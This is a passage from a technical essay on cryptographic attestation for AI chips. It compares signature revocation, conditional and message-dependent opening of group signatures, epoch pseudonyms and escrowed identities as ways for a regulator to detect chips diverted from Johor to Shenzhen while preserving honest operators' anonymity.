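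The security definition does not protect a wrongly accused chip either. Brickell and Li's 2007 proof leaves out the check of physical evidence, so the attacker in the proof may revoke an honest chip using any signature the chip has made. The scheme still counts as secure because the proof covers forgery and anonymity, not whether the chip deserved to be revoked. Later work adds a requirement called non-frameability. In Jeudy and Sanders' version, nobody can revoke an honest chip with a signature that the chip did not make. This does not help a wrongly accused chip in Johor, because the chip did make the signature on the list and someone reached a wrong conclusion about that signature.

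With anonymous attestation, the regulator doesn't know which operator to ask for an explanation, so the operator has to notice the failure and come forward. The algebra would allow an appeal in which the chip proves that $K_i = B_i^{f}$ for the disputed entry, showing that it made that signature without revealing any of its other reports. An inspector could then confirm that the chip is now in Johor, but not where it was on the day of the report. The operator would also have to identify the chip to clear it.

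Once the manager accepts the appeal, it can correct the error simply by deleting the entry. The chip can then sign again, because nothing in it has changed. If the list contains several of the chip's signatures, the manager must delete them all, and only the chip can identify them. Tsang and colleagues provide for deletion and suggest blocks of different lengths, such as a week for bad language and a month for posting copyrighted material. Intel's documentation describes deletion only when the issuer has since revoked the same chip by its key, making the entry unnecessary. Expiring entries would limit the harm of a mistake about location, but they would also readmit a diverted chip whose holder kept it offline until its entry expired.

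### Who may add entries

Intel puts the issuer in charge of the list. A verifier that wants to exclude a signer sends the issuer a request, and the issuer decides whether to grant it. For weaker suspicions, Intel offers a blacklist that each verifier keeps for itself. This blacklist works only in the linkable "name base" mode, and chips don't have to prove anything about its entries.

The manager should require the complete signature before adding an entry, because a pair alone is weak evidence. Benoy notes that a verifier can transform a pair before submitting it. For example, raising both numbers in $(B, K)$ to the same power $r$ gives $(B^{r}, K^{r})$, which still satisfies the equation for the same $f$. Anyone who has seen one report from an honest chip could therefore make new pairs and pass them off as evidence from Shenzhen. The manager can reject them by checking the whole signature,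 including the landmark's random number in the signed message.

The published list, however, contains only the pairs. As Jeudy and Sanders point out, this lets a dishonest list-keeper add malformed entries that the chips cannot detect, and most EPID designs assume that the list-keeper is honest. Brickell and Li proposed in 2007 that a list-keeper who is not fully trusted should publish the full signature behind each entry. Jeudy and Sanders think that having a chip check all of these signatures before producing each new one would hardly be acceptable in practice. They prove their own scheme secure against lists written by an attacker, using a stricter model that Sanders and Traoré proposed in 2021. Each verifier could then safely keep its own list, and a regulator's list would bind only the verifiers that chose to adopt it.

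Control of the list also matters for privacy, because a chip's signature against a list shows that the chip made none of the signatures on it. Benoy warns that someone who manipulates the list may be able to link members to their signatures. The regulator in the Johor example could try this on a chip in Shenzhen that still answers challenges. It takes the 10,000 reports from the last week before the move, puts the pairs from half of them on a list, and sends the chip a challenge with that list. The chip signs only if its old report is in the other half. The regulator then halves the remaining reports and repeats. After at most 14 challenges, it has found the one report that the chip sent from Johor, and with it the network address of the data centre that lost the chip.

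In Brickell and Li's slides, the chip holds the revocation authority's public key and responds only to revocation lists signed by that authority. This stops a cloud customer or a rival company from tracing chips with a list of its own. But a regulator that both collects the reports and signs the list could still trace an anonymous chip whenever it liked, even without a report from a forbidden location.

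## Opening a signature only when the location is forbidden

Signature-based revocation can exclude a chip in Shenzhen, but the regulator never learns which of the 10,000 chips it is. To get a serial number from an anonymous report, someone must be able to open the signature, meaning identify its signer. In a group signature scheme, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, an opener can do this with a special key, while the signer stays anonymous to everyone else. Brickell and Li describe EPID as a group signature scheme without an opener.

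### How an opener names a chip

Suppose that when a chip joins the group, the issuer records an identity number $id$ next to the chip's serial number. The opener has a secret key $y$ and publishes $Y = g^{y}$, where $g$ is a public number. To sign, the chip picks a random number $r$ and encrypts its identity to the opener as

$$C_1 = g^{r}, \qquad C_2 = id \cdot Y^{r}.$$

The chip adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's credential for $id$, knows the secret that belongs to $id$, and has encrypted that same $id$. Without the proof, it could encrypt another chip's number or a meaningless one. A verifier can check the proof but cannot read the number. The opener computes $C_1^{y}$, which equals $Y^{r}$, and divides $C_2$ by it to get $id$. The issuer's records then give the serial number. (Real schemes use a stronger form of encryption, so that an attacker cannot alter a signature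 and learn the signer from the opener's answer.)

The opener can also prove that it named the right signer. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) summarises a model in which the opener outputs the signer's identity with a proof that anyone can check against the signature. In this model, nobody can falsely accuse an honest member of signing or make a signature that opens to two different members. A regulator could therefore show a court which chip made a report without the court having to trust the opener.

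Brickell and Li considered giving EPID's revocation manager the power to open signatures and decided against it. An opener can identify the signing device "for any signatures at any time" without the user's knowledge. EPID users can check the revocation lists, and Brickell and Li say that a user who isn't on them can be sure nobody is tracing the device. This holds only if the list-keeper is honest, because manipulated lists can be used for tracing. In the Johor example, an opener could identify which of the 10,000 chips sent each weekly report. Anonymity would not hide an operator's fleet from a foreign agency that held the opening key.

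Conditional opening is meant to let the opener identify chips in forbidden locations while removing most of its power to identify other signers. The chip signs a region code, such as "MY" for Malaysia or "CN" for China, and the opener can identify the signer only if the code is forbidden. We assume for now that the chip has a correct code to sign.

A report also needs the landmark's random number, so that nobody can replay an old report. If that number counts as part of the message, the message is never just "CN", and a rule about the message "CN" never applies. The chip would have to tie its encrypted identity to the region code alone, while its proof covers both the code and the random number. The published schemes treat the message as one piece, but splitting it looks like a small change.

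### An admitter who must approve

*Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) divides the power to open a signature between two parties, an opener and an admitter. The opener's key works only together with a token from the admitter, and each token is for one message. Neither party can identify a signer alone.

The method relies on identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key and an authority can produce the matching private key. Here the text is the signed message and the authority is the admitter. Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, build a version that would work roughly as follows for a chip in Shenzhen:

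1. The chip encrypts its identity with the text "CN" as the public key.
2. It encrypts the result again under the opener's key, and proves that it did both steps correctly.
3. The opener receives the report and removes the outer layer, but still cannot read the identity.
4. The admitter issues the token for "CN", which is the private key that matches this text.
5. The opener removes the inner layer with the token and looks up the serial number.

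One token opens every signature on the message it was issued for. If all 64 chips report from Shenzhen, the admitter issues one token and the opener can identify all of them, while the reports marked "MY" stay closed. Emura and colleagues give the example of an automated car park where drivers sign the date as they enter. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues the token for that day. The opener then learns the identity of every driver who entered that day, including the innocent ones, because the condition for opening depends only on the message.

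The admitter can also give up its power to approve new messages. Emura and colleagues point out that it can erase its key once it expects to approve no more, and the tokens it has already issued will keep working. A regulator could have the admitter issue tokens for a fixed list of countries and then destroy the key in front of witnesses. The operators would still have to trust that no copy survived.

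Bartusek, Garg and colleagues object in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* that nothing in the public parameters limits the messages on which the opener and the admitter can open signatures. If the two cooperate, they can identify who made every signature without breaking the protocol. Watanabe and Emura (2026) offer a partial answer in *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*. They define public verifiability, which lets anyone check that a token opens signatures on a given message, and show that three existing schemes meet the definition. An admitter could then publish its tokens and prove that it generated them honestly, but this would not reveal a token that it passed to the opener in secret.

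The setup in the schemes of Emura and colleagues and of Libert and Joye also suits chips poorly. Whoever sets up the system generates every member's signing key, which fixes the membership from the start. But a chip's attestation key should never exist outside the chip, and new chips join the group with every shipment. *Dynamic Group Signatures with Message Dependent Opening and Non-Interactive Signing* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023) reports that most known constructions have fixed membership, and that the only earlier exception had a problem with anonymity against the admitter. The paper's own scheme lets members join later.

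Signature size is less of a problem. Libert and Joye's signatures take 68 kB for a group of about a million members, and their formula gives about 49 kB for 10,000 chips, which is small for a weekly report. Emura and colleagues' version takes under 500 bytes, but its security level is lower than designers now aim for, and its security proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

### A forbidden set in the public key

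Bartusek and colleagues want to trace people who send known child sexual abuse material through encrypted messaging services, without letting the service trace anyone else. In their set pre-constrained group signatures, the group's public key encodes a set $D$ of messages. The group manager, who holds the master secret key, can open a signature, revealing the signer, only if the signed message is in $D$. Each member picks its own signing secret, which the manager never learns, so the manager cannot forge a member's signature.

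With a single forbidden code, the central step is short. Let $H$ be a public function that turns a region code into an element of the group. The manager picks a secret $\alpha$ and publishes

$$A = g^{\alpha}, \qquad B = H(\text{CN})^{\alpha}.$$

A chip that signs region code $x$ picks random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and computes

$$Q = g^{\beta} H(x)^{\gamma}, \qquad S = A^{\beta} B^{\gamma}.$$

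It sends $Q$ and the product $S \cdot id$, with a proof that it followed these steps and holds a credential for $id$. If $x$ is "CN", then

$$S = g^{\alpha\beta} H(\text{CN})^{\alpha\gamma} = Q^{\alpha},$$

so the manager computes $Q^{\alpha}$ and divides it out to get $id$. If $x$ is "MY", then $Q$ contains $H(\text{MY})$ while $S$ still contains $H(\text{CN})$, and the two no longer match. $S$ is then a uniformly random mask, even for someone who knows $\alpha$.

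For example, take remainders after division by 23, with $g = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $H(\text{CN}) = 4$, so that $A = 8$ and $B = 18$. A chip with $id = 6$ picks $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. If it signs "CN", it gets $Q = 16$ and $S = 2$, and sends 16 and 12. The manager computes $16^3 = 2$, divides 12 by 2 and gets 6. If the chip signs "MY" with $H(\text{MY}) = 9$, it gets $Q = 13$ and again $S = 2$, and sends 13 and 12. The manager computes $13^3 = 12$, divides 12 by 12 and gets 1 instead of 6.

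For a larger set, the manager publishes a table with one such $B$ for each forbidden message. Each message has only two possible places in the table, so the chip encrypts its identity twice, however long the table is. Signing takes tens of milliseconds, and a signature is about 3.5 kB.

A dishonest manager could put every region into the table. To prevent this, Bartusek and colleagues add an outside authority. The manager must prove to the authority that each entry either encodes an approved message or is a dummy that cannot open anything. The authority then signs the table, and a member refuses to use a table without that signature. Several authorities can share the task, so that the manager may include only messages they all approve. The protection fails if the manager and all the authorities are corrupt when they create the key.

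In the original application, the set must stay secret because it describes illegal images. Here the list of forbidden countries is public, so the manager could publish the table with its proofs, and each operator could run the authority's check itself. This is probably the strongest assurance any of these schemes could give an operator in Johor, since it would not depend on anyone behaving well later.

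### A condition on hidden facts

*Bifurcated Signatures*, by Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, lets the condition depend on more than the message. A public rule $P(M, id, w)$ takes the message $M$, the signer's identity $id$ and a secret $w$ that the signer holds. The signature is traceable if $P = 0$ and anonymous if $P = 1$. One example in the paper is a payment that authorities can trace only if it exceeds a certain amount and goes between two particular countries.

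For a location report, $w$ could be the chip's coordinates. The chip would sign in these steps:

1. It commits to $id$ and $w$, which fixes both values without revealing them.
2. It computes $P$, which is 0 if the coordinates are in a forbidden region.
3. It encrypts the product $(1 - P) \cdot id$ to the opener.
4. It proves that it did all of this correctly.

If the chip is in Johor, the encrypted number is zero, so there is no identity to recover. The anonymity is then unconditional: it holds against unlimited computing power and against someone who has all the authorities' keys. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the opener recovers $id$. Only the opener can tell the two kinds of signature apart, so an outsider who collects the reports doesn't learn where the chips are.

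The rule can also depend on the chip's identity. If the identity recorded the country the chip is licensed for, one rule could cover chips for Malaysia and chips for Thailand, and each chip would become traceable only outside that country. A fixed set of region codes cannot do this unless the regulator creates a separate group for each country.

A signer knows the value of $P$ before signing and can decide not to sign. Libert and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a journalist can find out in advance whether a signature is safe. For an export regulator it is a weakness, because the holder in Shenzhen gets the same warning. The scheme prevents a signer from cheating on the rule itself, but the proof covers only the coordinates the chip used. If the holder supplies false coordinates in Johor, the chip produces a valid proof that those coordinates are in Johor. Libert and colleagues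 describe their version based on lattices, a type of mathematics that designers expect to resist quantum computers, as only a first feasibility result.

### Sharing the opening key

A regulator can require several parties to agree before a signature is opened, instead of restricting which signatures can be opened. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* describes a scheme in which each of several tracing managers holds part of the opening key. To open a signature, each manager uses its part to compute a share from the signature, without communicating with the others. Anyone can check the shares and combine them to recover the signer's identity. The signer stays anonymous as long as at least one manager's part of the key stays secret, and the managers cannot frame an honest member even if all of them are corrupt.

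For the chips in Johor, the managers could be BIS, NVIDIA and a Malaysian agency. The Malaysian agency could block any request it thought unjustified, but it could also block a justified one, or lose its key. If any two of the three managers were enough, a deadlock would be less likely, but BIS and NVIDIA could act without Malaysia.

If all the managers agree, they can open any signature. They also have to act on every signature separately, so naming 64 chips takes 192 shares from three managers, whereas an admitter would issue one token. Libert and Joye make this comparison for larger cases, such as the police asking who used a metro line during a certain period. Diversion cases would probably be small enough that the extra work wouldn't matter.

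### The verdict comes after the signature

So far the chip has had a correct region code to sign. With delay-based location verification, no such code exists when the chip signs, because the landmark can work out the distance only once the signature arrives. By then the chip has already encrypted its identity and signed a message that contains no region. The papers on conditional opening don't seem to discuss this problem, probably because an image or a payment is complete before anyone signs it. The argument that follows is therefore an inference from how the schemes work, not a published result.

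A chip that reports its own position avoids the problem because it reads the position before signing. But it has to rely on evidence that is easy to fake, because evidence that is hard to fake becomes available only after the chip has signed.

Message-dependent opening can handle this if the message is the landmark's random number instead of a region code. The chip encrypts its identity using that number as the message. If the reply proves that the chip is in Shenzhen, the landmark sends its timing record to the admitter, who issues a token for that one number. The opener can then open only that signature. Emura and colleagues mention an anomaly-detection system that works in the same order, with the admitter analysing the signed data before issuing tokens for the suspicious items. A shared opening key also works, since its managers can look at the timing record before they compute their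 shares.

However, this solution weakens the condition. A random number signed by a chip in Johor looks just like one signed by a chip in Shenzhen, so the chip in Johor is protected only by the judgement of the admitter or the tracing managers, and no longer by the cryptography.

Set pre-constrained and bifurcated signatures cannot wait for a verdict in this way. The forbidden set already exists when the landmark picks its random number, and the rule $P$ needs its inputs when the chip signs. The regulator could add a second round:

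1. The landmark times the chip's signature on a random number, as before.
2. It works out the region and sends the chip a signed verdict, such as "CN".
3. The chip checks the landmark's signature and signs the verdict with the conditional scheme.

Both replies must come from the same chip. Otherwise a chip in Johor could answer the timed challenge for one in Shenzhen, which would then sign the verdict "MY". The chip could prevent this by using the same random base $B$ in both rounds, as in EPID. Then $K = B^{f}$ is also the same, which links the two replies to each other but not to any other report. Because the second round is untimed, signing can be slow. If the signature of Bartusek and colleagues were the timed reply and took 20 ms, it would add 2,000 km to the distance bound at fibre speed unless the verifier subtracted the signing time.

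But the second round lets the holder withhold the signature that can be opened. The holder in Shenzhen controls the network cable and can drop the verdict or the chip's answer to it. Encrypting the verdict wouldn't help, because the holder already knows where the chip is. The landmark then has only the valid, timed signature from the first round, which nobody can open. It can still submit that signature for signature-based revocation, which excludes the chip without identifying it. The regulator could also refuse to count a report until the chip has finished both rounds, but it would then be treating an unfinished report as a missing one.

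The regulator could try to avoid the extra round by making the landmark's name the condition. If the forbidden set contains "Hong Kong landmark", the operator can tell before the chip signs that its answer will be traceable. Operators in Johor could ignore challenges from Hong Kong and stay anonymous, but a smuggler would ignore them too. A chip in Johor that answered by mistake would lose its anonymity however slow its reply was.

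### What a serial number adds, and what it costs

Opening one signature can cast suspicion on many chips. With the serial number, the regulator can find the sale, and the sales records may show that the same buyer received all eight of the servers now in Shenzhen. The regulator then has good reason to suspect 64 chips after a single report, where signature-based revocation would need a report from each. It can also ask the buyer for an explanation. Identifying the chip does not by itself exclude it, because the regulator still doesn't know the secret key $f$ and so can't add it to the private-key list.

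The opener's proof can also serve as evidence. Bartusek and colleagues argue that a service must be able to convince law enforcement of who sent illegal content, not just identify the sender for itself. They therefore chose strong protection against framing and accepted that senders cannot deny their messages. In an export case, the proof would establish which chip signed, but not where the chip was or who moved it there. Evidence of its location depends on the landmark's timing record.

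Location errors are more serious for opening than for revocation, because the revocation manager can undo a mistaken listing, but the opener will still know the chip's serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes location tracking by response times as "relatively low precision", so only a reply fast enough to prove that the chip is in China should produce the code "CN". If chips reported their own positions, a competitor could expose an honest operator's chips by faking GPS signals. However, a regulator that has the operator's name can contact the operator and clear up a mistake without waiting for the operator to notice it.

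An admitter can guard against such errors by reviewing the evidence before issuing a token. In the set pre-constrained scheme, the manager can immediately open any report that contains a forbidden code. It would be safer to require several forbidden reports from one chip before anyone could open them. Bartusek and colleagues considered such a threshold but left it for future work because they saw no immediate way to add it efficiently to their group signatures.

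The forbidden set may also grow. A regulator that begins with China could later add other countries, or regions inside a permitted one. If the chips sign region codes under message-dependent opening, the regulator needs only one new token, which also works on old reports. With a token for "MY", the opener could identify every chip in Johor from years of stored reports. In the set pre-constrained scheme, the manager must create and distribute a new public key, and reports signed under the old key would stay closed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that manufacturers could introduce automated location checks through a firmware update, and a new key could reach the chips in the same way. Operators would see the new key and the wider set, but might have to accept them to keep their licences. Bifurcated signatures give similar protection, since a new rule does not affect signatures made under the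 old one.

Message-dependent opening, with a separate token for each report and an admitter independent of the agency that holds the opening key, is probably the most workable choice for reports that depend on timing. It needs no second round, and the admitter can examine each case. Its protection against abuse depends on the two institutions, though, so an operator who doesn't trust them would have reason to prefer EPID.

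Like signature-based revocation, opening a signature requires at least one report from the forbidden location. It fails if smugglers disconnect the servers before they can report from there, but it works if a good-faith buyer in Shenzhen leaves the reporting software running. Identifying that buyer's chips could be more useful to the regulator than adding them to a revocation list, because the regulator could trace them to the operator in Johor and then to the broker who resold the servers.

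## What silence reveals

If a smuggler disconnects the servers before moving them, the regulator never receives a signature from Shenzhen, so it has nothing to revoke or open. The only trace is a shortfall in the reports from Johor. With identifiable attestation, that shortfall is useful by itself. The IAPS report by Brass and Aarne treats chips that stop reporting their location as suspicious. With unlinkable reports, the regulator might not notice that anything is missing.

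### One chip, sixty-five reports

Suppose an operator in Johor sold the 64 chips itself and wants to hide the sale. It changes its reporting software so that one of its remaining chips reports 65 times a week. Each signature uses a new random base, so the verifier cannot distinguish 65 reports by one chip from single reports by 65 chips. The verifier receives the expected 10,000 signatures, all valid and all fast enough to have come from Johor. Nobody has forged a signature or extracted a key. Unlinkable reports prove only that at least one genuine chip is near the landmark, however many arrive.

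DAA's fixed base, which gives a chip the same $N$ every time, repairs this. Camenisch suggests deriving the base from an agreed name with a hash function. For weekly reports, the name can be the epoch, meaning the reporting period. Each report then contains

$$K_e = H(e)^{f}$$

where $e$ is a label such as "2026, week 41", $H$ is a public function that turns the label into an element of the group, and $f$ is the chip's secret key. $K_e$ is the chip's epoch pseudonym. The chip also proves that the exponent is the key its credential certifies, so it has only one valid pseudonym per week. The verifier counts different pseudonyms instead of reports, and a chip that answers 65 times counts once.

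Like the earlier examples, this one uses remainders after division by 23. If $H$ gives 4 for one week and 9 for the next, a chip with $f = 3$ has the pseudonyms 18 and 16, while a chip with $f = 5$ has 12 and 8. The verifier sees two chips each week. With numbers of realistic size, it cannot match the first week's pseudonyms to the second week's, under the same Diffie-Hellman assumption that protects EPID signatures.

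Lueks, Alpár and colleagues use almost the same pseudonym to speed up revocation on smart cards in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*. They warn against letting the verifier supply the base, because a dishonest verifier could keep one base $g$ and send $g^{x}$ each week with a new $x$ that it knows. The bases would look unrelated, but the verifier could remove $x$ from every answer and recover $g^{f}$, a permanent identifier for the chip. In their scheme, users therefore compute the base themselves. In a data centre, the operator's own computer can do this, and the verifier can repeat the calculation to check that the chip used the right base.

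Lueks and colleagues also hash the verifier's name into the base so that two verifiers cannot compare their records. To count chips, however, all the landmarks have to share a name. If landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur used separate names, one chip could report to both and be counted twice.

The issuer must also certify only one key per chip. Camenisch lets the issuer decide how many credentials a TPM may have under different keys, and says the issuer should renew the credential for a key it has already accepted. A chip with 65 certified keys would have 65 pseudonyms a week, and the count would fail again.

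*Service and Timeframe Dependent Unlinkable One-Time Pseudonyms*, by Verslype and De Decker (2009), limits how often someone can use a service in a given period while keeping all the visits unlinkable. This would suit chips that must report several times a week. For counting chips, however, some linkability helps, because a chip with a congested line can try again later in the week and the verifier can keep its fastest reply without counting the chip twice.

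The regulator can also choose to count only replies that arrive fast enough to prove a chip is near Singapore. A diverted chip then lowers the count whether its holder unplugs it or lets it answer too slowly from Shenzhen. Staying silent therefore doesn't help the holder, as it would if the regulator needed a signature from the forbidden place. But the regulator learns only how many chips are missing, not which ones.

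### How suspicious a missing chip is

Honest chips miss reports too, because of power cuts, repairs and network faults. Let $D$ be the number of diverted chips, all silent, $G$ the number of honest chips and $q$ the share of honest chips that are silent. The probability that a silent chip is diverted is then

$$P = \frac{D}{D + qG}.$$

In the Johor example, $D$ is 64 and $G$ is 9,936. Suppose that 1% of honest chips miss any given week. About 99 honest chips are then silent along with the 64, and a silent chip is diverted with probability 64/163, or about 39%. If only 0.1% of honest chips stay silent for four weeks in a row, about 10 remain, and the probability rises to 87%. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. The result also depends on how many chips the smugglers took:

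| Diverted chips | Honest chips silent (assumed) | Silent chips in total | Chance that a silent chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% for one week | 163 | 39% |
| 64 | 0.1% for four weeks | 74 | 87% |
| 8 | 1% for one week | 108 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.1% for four weeks | 18 | 44% |

If missed weeks were independent, an honest chip would have a 1 in 100 million chance of missing four in a row. The 0.1% rate is instead based on the assumption that a tenth of the chips missing in any week have a lasting problem, such as a failed board or a server in storage.

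With weekly pseudonyms, the verifier can see that about 163 chips are missing each week, but not whether they are the same chips. To find out which chips have been silent for four weeks, it needs a second pseudonym whose epoch lasts four weeks. If a chip put both pseudonyms in the same message, the longer one would link its weekly reports for a month. The chip can avoid this by sending the four-week pseudonym once, in a separate report with its own timed reply.

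The regulator doesn't know $D$ either. It sees that 163 chips are silent and has to decide whether that is more than usual. If chips failed independently at a rate of 1%, the weekly count would usually stay within about 20 of 100, so 163 would be alarming. But chips in the same server tend to go silent together. If whole servers drop out at the same rate, the usual variation is nearly three times as large, and a week without any smuggling could come close to 163 by chance. The four-week count is much clearer, because the regulator would expect about one silent server and finds nine.

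Patient smugglers could remove one chip a week. Each removal would change the weekly count by one, which nobody would notice among 100 ordinary absences. The smuggled chips would accumulate, but so would broken ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the 1,056 GPUs per year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would lose 45 a year, or slightly less than one a week. After 64 weeks, the smugglers would have 64 chips and about 55 others would have failed, so there would be about a 54% chance that a permanently silent chip had been diverted.

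A year's total might still reveal the smuggling, since 97 chips would have disappeared instead of 45, but only if the regulator has a reliable figure for normal losses. The study's rate amounts to about five replacements a year in a single fleet, and comparable published figures seem to be scarce. A commercial cluster might run its chips harder and lose 1% a year without any smuggling. The regulator could avoid relying on the rate by requiring operators to hand in failed chips, which a smuggler couldn't do for a chip in Shenzhen.

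### A roll call

The regulator can order a roll call to get from a count to serial numbers. Every chip must identify itself once by a deadline, using the ordinary certificate that NVIDIA's chips already have. The regulator can then find the missing serial numbers by elimination, as with identifiable attestation. In the example, a four-week roll call would produce about 74 missing serial numbers, 64 of them from Shenzhen.

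A roll call reduces every honest operator's privacy. The regulator learns which chips are running on that date and which network addresses they respond from, which is much of what anonymity was supposed to hide. It doesn't learn which weekly reports a chip sent before or afterwards, as long as the chip leaves its epoch pseudonym out of its response. Monthly roll calls would in practice be a return to identifiable attestation. The licence should therefore specify how large a shortfall justifies a roll call.

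The regulator can also start with a narrower question. Camenisch describes credentials with several attributes, some of which the holder can reveal while hiding the rest. If the issuer records the buyer as an attribute, each chip can reveal only its buyer and an epoch pseudonym. If one operator bought 1,000 of the chips and only 936 answer, the regulator knows whom to question and can limit the full roll call to that operator. Brass and Aarne expect that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips, such as those with the same buyer, than single chips. The answers to the narrower question still reveal the size of every operator's fleet.

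The regulator could also call a random sample of chips by serial number. A sample of 100 of the 10,000 chips has about a 47% chance of including at least one of the 64, and a sample of 500 has a 96% chance. The other operators' chips stay anonymous, but a failure to answer proves little in a week when 1% of legitimately held chips are also silent.

### An identity that opens when a report is missing

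Alternatively, each chip could leave its identity with someone in advance, under a rule that reveals it only if the chip fails to report. The simplest version uses the escrow agent in the scheme by Lueks and colleagues. Each credential contains a random number $r$, separate from the secret key, and the agent keeps a list of every $r$ so that it can help revoke a credential given sufficient evidence. If the chips used $r$ instead of $f$ in their epoch pseudonyms, the agent could compute all 10,000 pseudonyms for the week and see which are missing. The regulator could then use the issuer's records to match the missing pseudonyms to serial numbers.

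Lueks and colleagues designed their scheme to revoke particular credentials, so this use of the escrow agent is an inference from it. It would be quick and would need nothing from the silent chips. But Lueks and colleagues warn that the agent can link a user's actions even if nobody has revoked the credential, so the operators would have to trust the agent never to do this.

Camenisch, Gross and Heydt-Benjamin (2010), in *Cryptographic Encoding And Decoding Of Secret Data*, an IBM patent application, describe a scheme that needs less trust. They want customers to use an online service anonymously, unless they fail to pay. The customer's identity goes into a "time capsule", which they had proposed in a 2009 article, *Accountable privacy supporting services*. It works as follows:

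1. The customer encrypts their identity in the capsule, gives it to the service provider, and proves that it contains a valid identity and that the provider can open it if the bill stays unpaid.
2. After paying, the customer gets a receipt from the bank and posts it on a public bulletin board. The receipt has a blinded transaction number, so it doesn't show who paid.
3. When the payment deadline passes, an independent time server publishes a code for that date.
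4. The provider asks a separate revocation authority for the key to the capsule.
5. The authority looks for the receipt. If it finds one, it refuses. Otherwise it uses the time code to compute the key, and the provider opens the capsule.

Nobody can open a capsule before the deadline, even if the provider and the authority collude, because the key depends on a code that the time server hasn't published yet. The cryptography doesn't enforce the payment condition, so after the deadline, customers who have paid depend on the authority to honour their receipts.

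No published scheme appears to do this for missing chip reports, so the following adaptation is derived here. In each four-week period, a chip would deposit a capsule containing its serial number, with a deadline at the end of the next period. If the chip reported during that next period, it would get a receipt for the old capsule and deposit a new one. At the deadline, the authority would release the keys that open any capsules without receipts. The 64 chips would have deposited their capsules before they were moved, so failing to report would expose their serial numbers.

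The chip would also have to prove that the capsule is its own. Otherwise a chip in Johor could collect the receipt for a chip in Shenzhen. The payment scheme needs this proof less because a service provider has little reason to care who pays a bill. The issuer could cover thefts from warehouses by collecting the first capsule before the chip leaves the factory and setting a deadline that allows for shipping and installation.

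Honest chips would lose their anonymity whenever they missed a deadline. With weekly deadlines and a 1% chance of missing each one, about 41% of honest chips would miss at least one a year, if the misses were independent. With four-week periods and a 0.1% chance, the share would be 1.3%. Opening a capsule would also show which earlier report the chip sent with it, and so the network address it used. This would help an investigator, but it would further reduce the privacy of an operator whose server had merely broken down.

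Whoever issues the receipts could abuse the scheme by withholding them. In the payment scheme, the bank issues them, and it doesn't gain from exposing customers. With chips, the landmark issues them, and a regulator that ran the landmark could ignore an honest chip's reports and then claim the serial number. An independent body should therefore run the landmarks, or the chips should post their reports publicly so that the authority can check them itself. A network attack that cut off Johor for the whole period would also open honest chips' capsules, unless the authority could extend the deadline.

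In *Revocable Privacy*, Hoepman prefers systems that release the data automatically when someone breaks a rule, without a trusted party to decide. One of his examples is digital cash that reveals its owner's identity if the owner spends the same coin twice, because the two payments together contain enough information to compute the identity. A silent chip provides no such information, so somebody has to establish that its report is missing, which probably requires another trusted party.

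For the Johor chips, a roll call limited to the operator with the shortfall seems the better choice. It uses certificates the chips already have and reveals identities only when there is a reason to look. Capsules would make sense if diversions were so frequent that the regulator needed names every month. A regulator that does not need names could let the silent chips' credentials expire.

### Asking for the chip itself

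A serial number from a roll call or a capsule is only a lead, since the chip may be broken or in storage. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking through what they call random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips against export records and send them back. If a chip didn't arrive in time or showed signs of tampering, BIS would investigate further or inspect the site.

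Because BIS chooses chips from sales records, return requests work even if the chips never attest. Avellar and Grunewald argue that these requests would add only a small fraction to the replacements data centres already make, and suggest lending operators spare chips in the meantime. The burden is small only if BIS asks for very few chips. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, 10,000 chips need about 45 replacements a year. Ten return requests would add little to that but have only a 6% chance of including one of the 64. A hundred requests would raise the chance to 47%, but would more than triple the number of chips staff have to remove.

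Return requests become much more efficient once the regulator has a list of silent chips. If the regulator requests five of the 163 chips missing in one week, there is about a 92% chance that at least one was diverted. If it requests just one of the 74 chips missing for four weeks, there is an 87% chance that the chip was diverted.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. A smuggler might fly a single chip back from Shenzhen in 48 hours, so it would be safer to request several at once. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, to make a last-minute shipment from elsewhere harder. They also warn that an owner could move a serial number onto another chip or send a replica. Staff can test a working chip by powering it on and asking it to attest. But a dead chip can't sign anything, so a smuggler could send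 a broken GPU with a copied label and claim that the requested chip had failed.

### Inspections and dummy servers

BIS or accredited auditors can also visit the data centre and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, but those records have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, which show total shipments but not what is in a building now. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year. Even without serial numbers, an inspector can notice if a building is too small for the chips it supposedly contains.

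Video inspections are cheaper than in-person visits but easier to fake, since AI can now generate convincing live video of a server room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a specific rack or holding up a code. They rate this method as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective.

The Super Micro case shows how a visit can go wrong. Prosecutors filed the indictment in New York on March 17, 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the charges concern a co-founder of the company, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside "fixer". Authorities arrested two of the men, but the manager remained a fugitive. Super Micro, which is not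 a defendant, told Fox News that it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the third man, a contractor.

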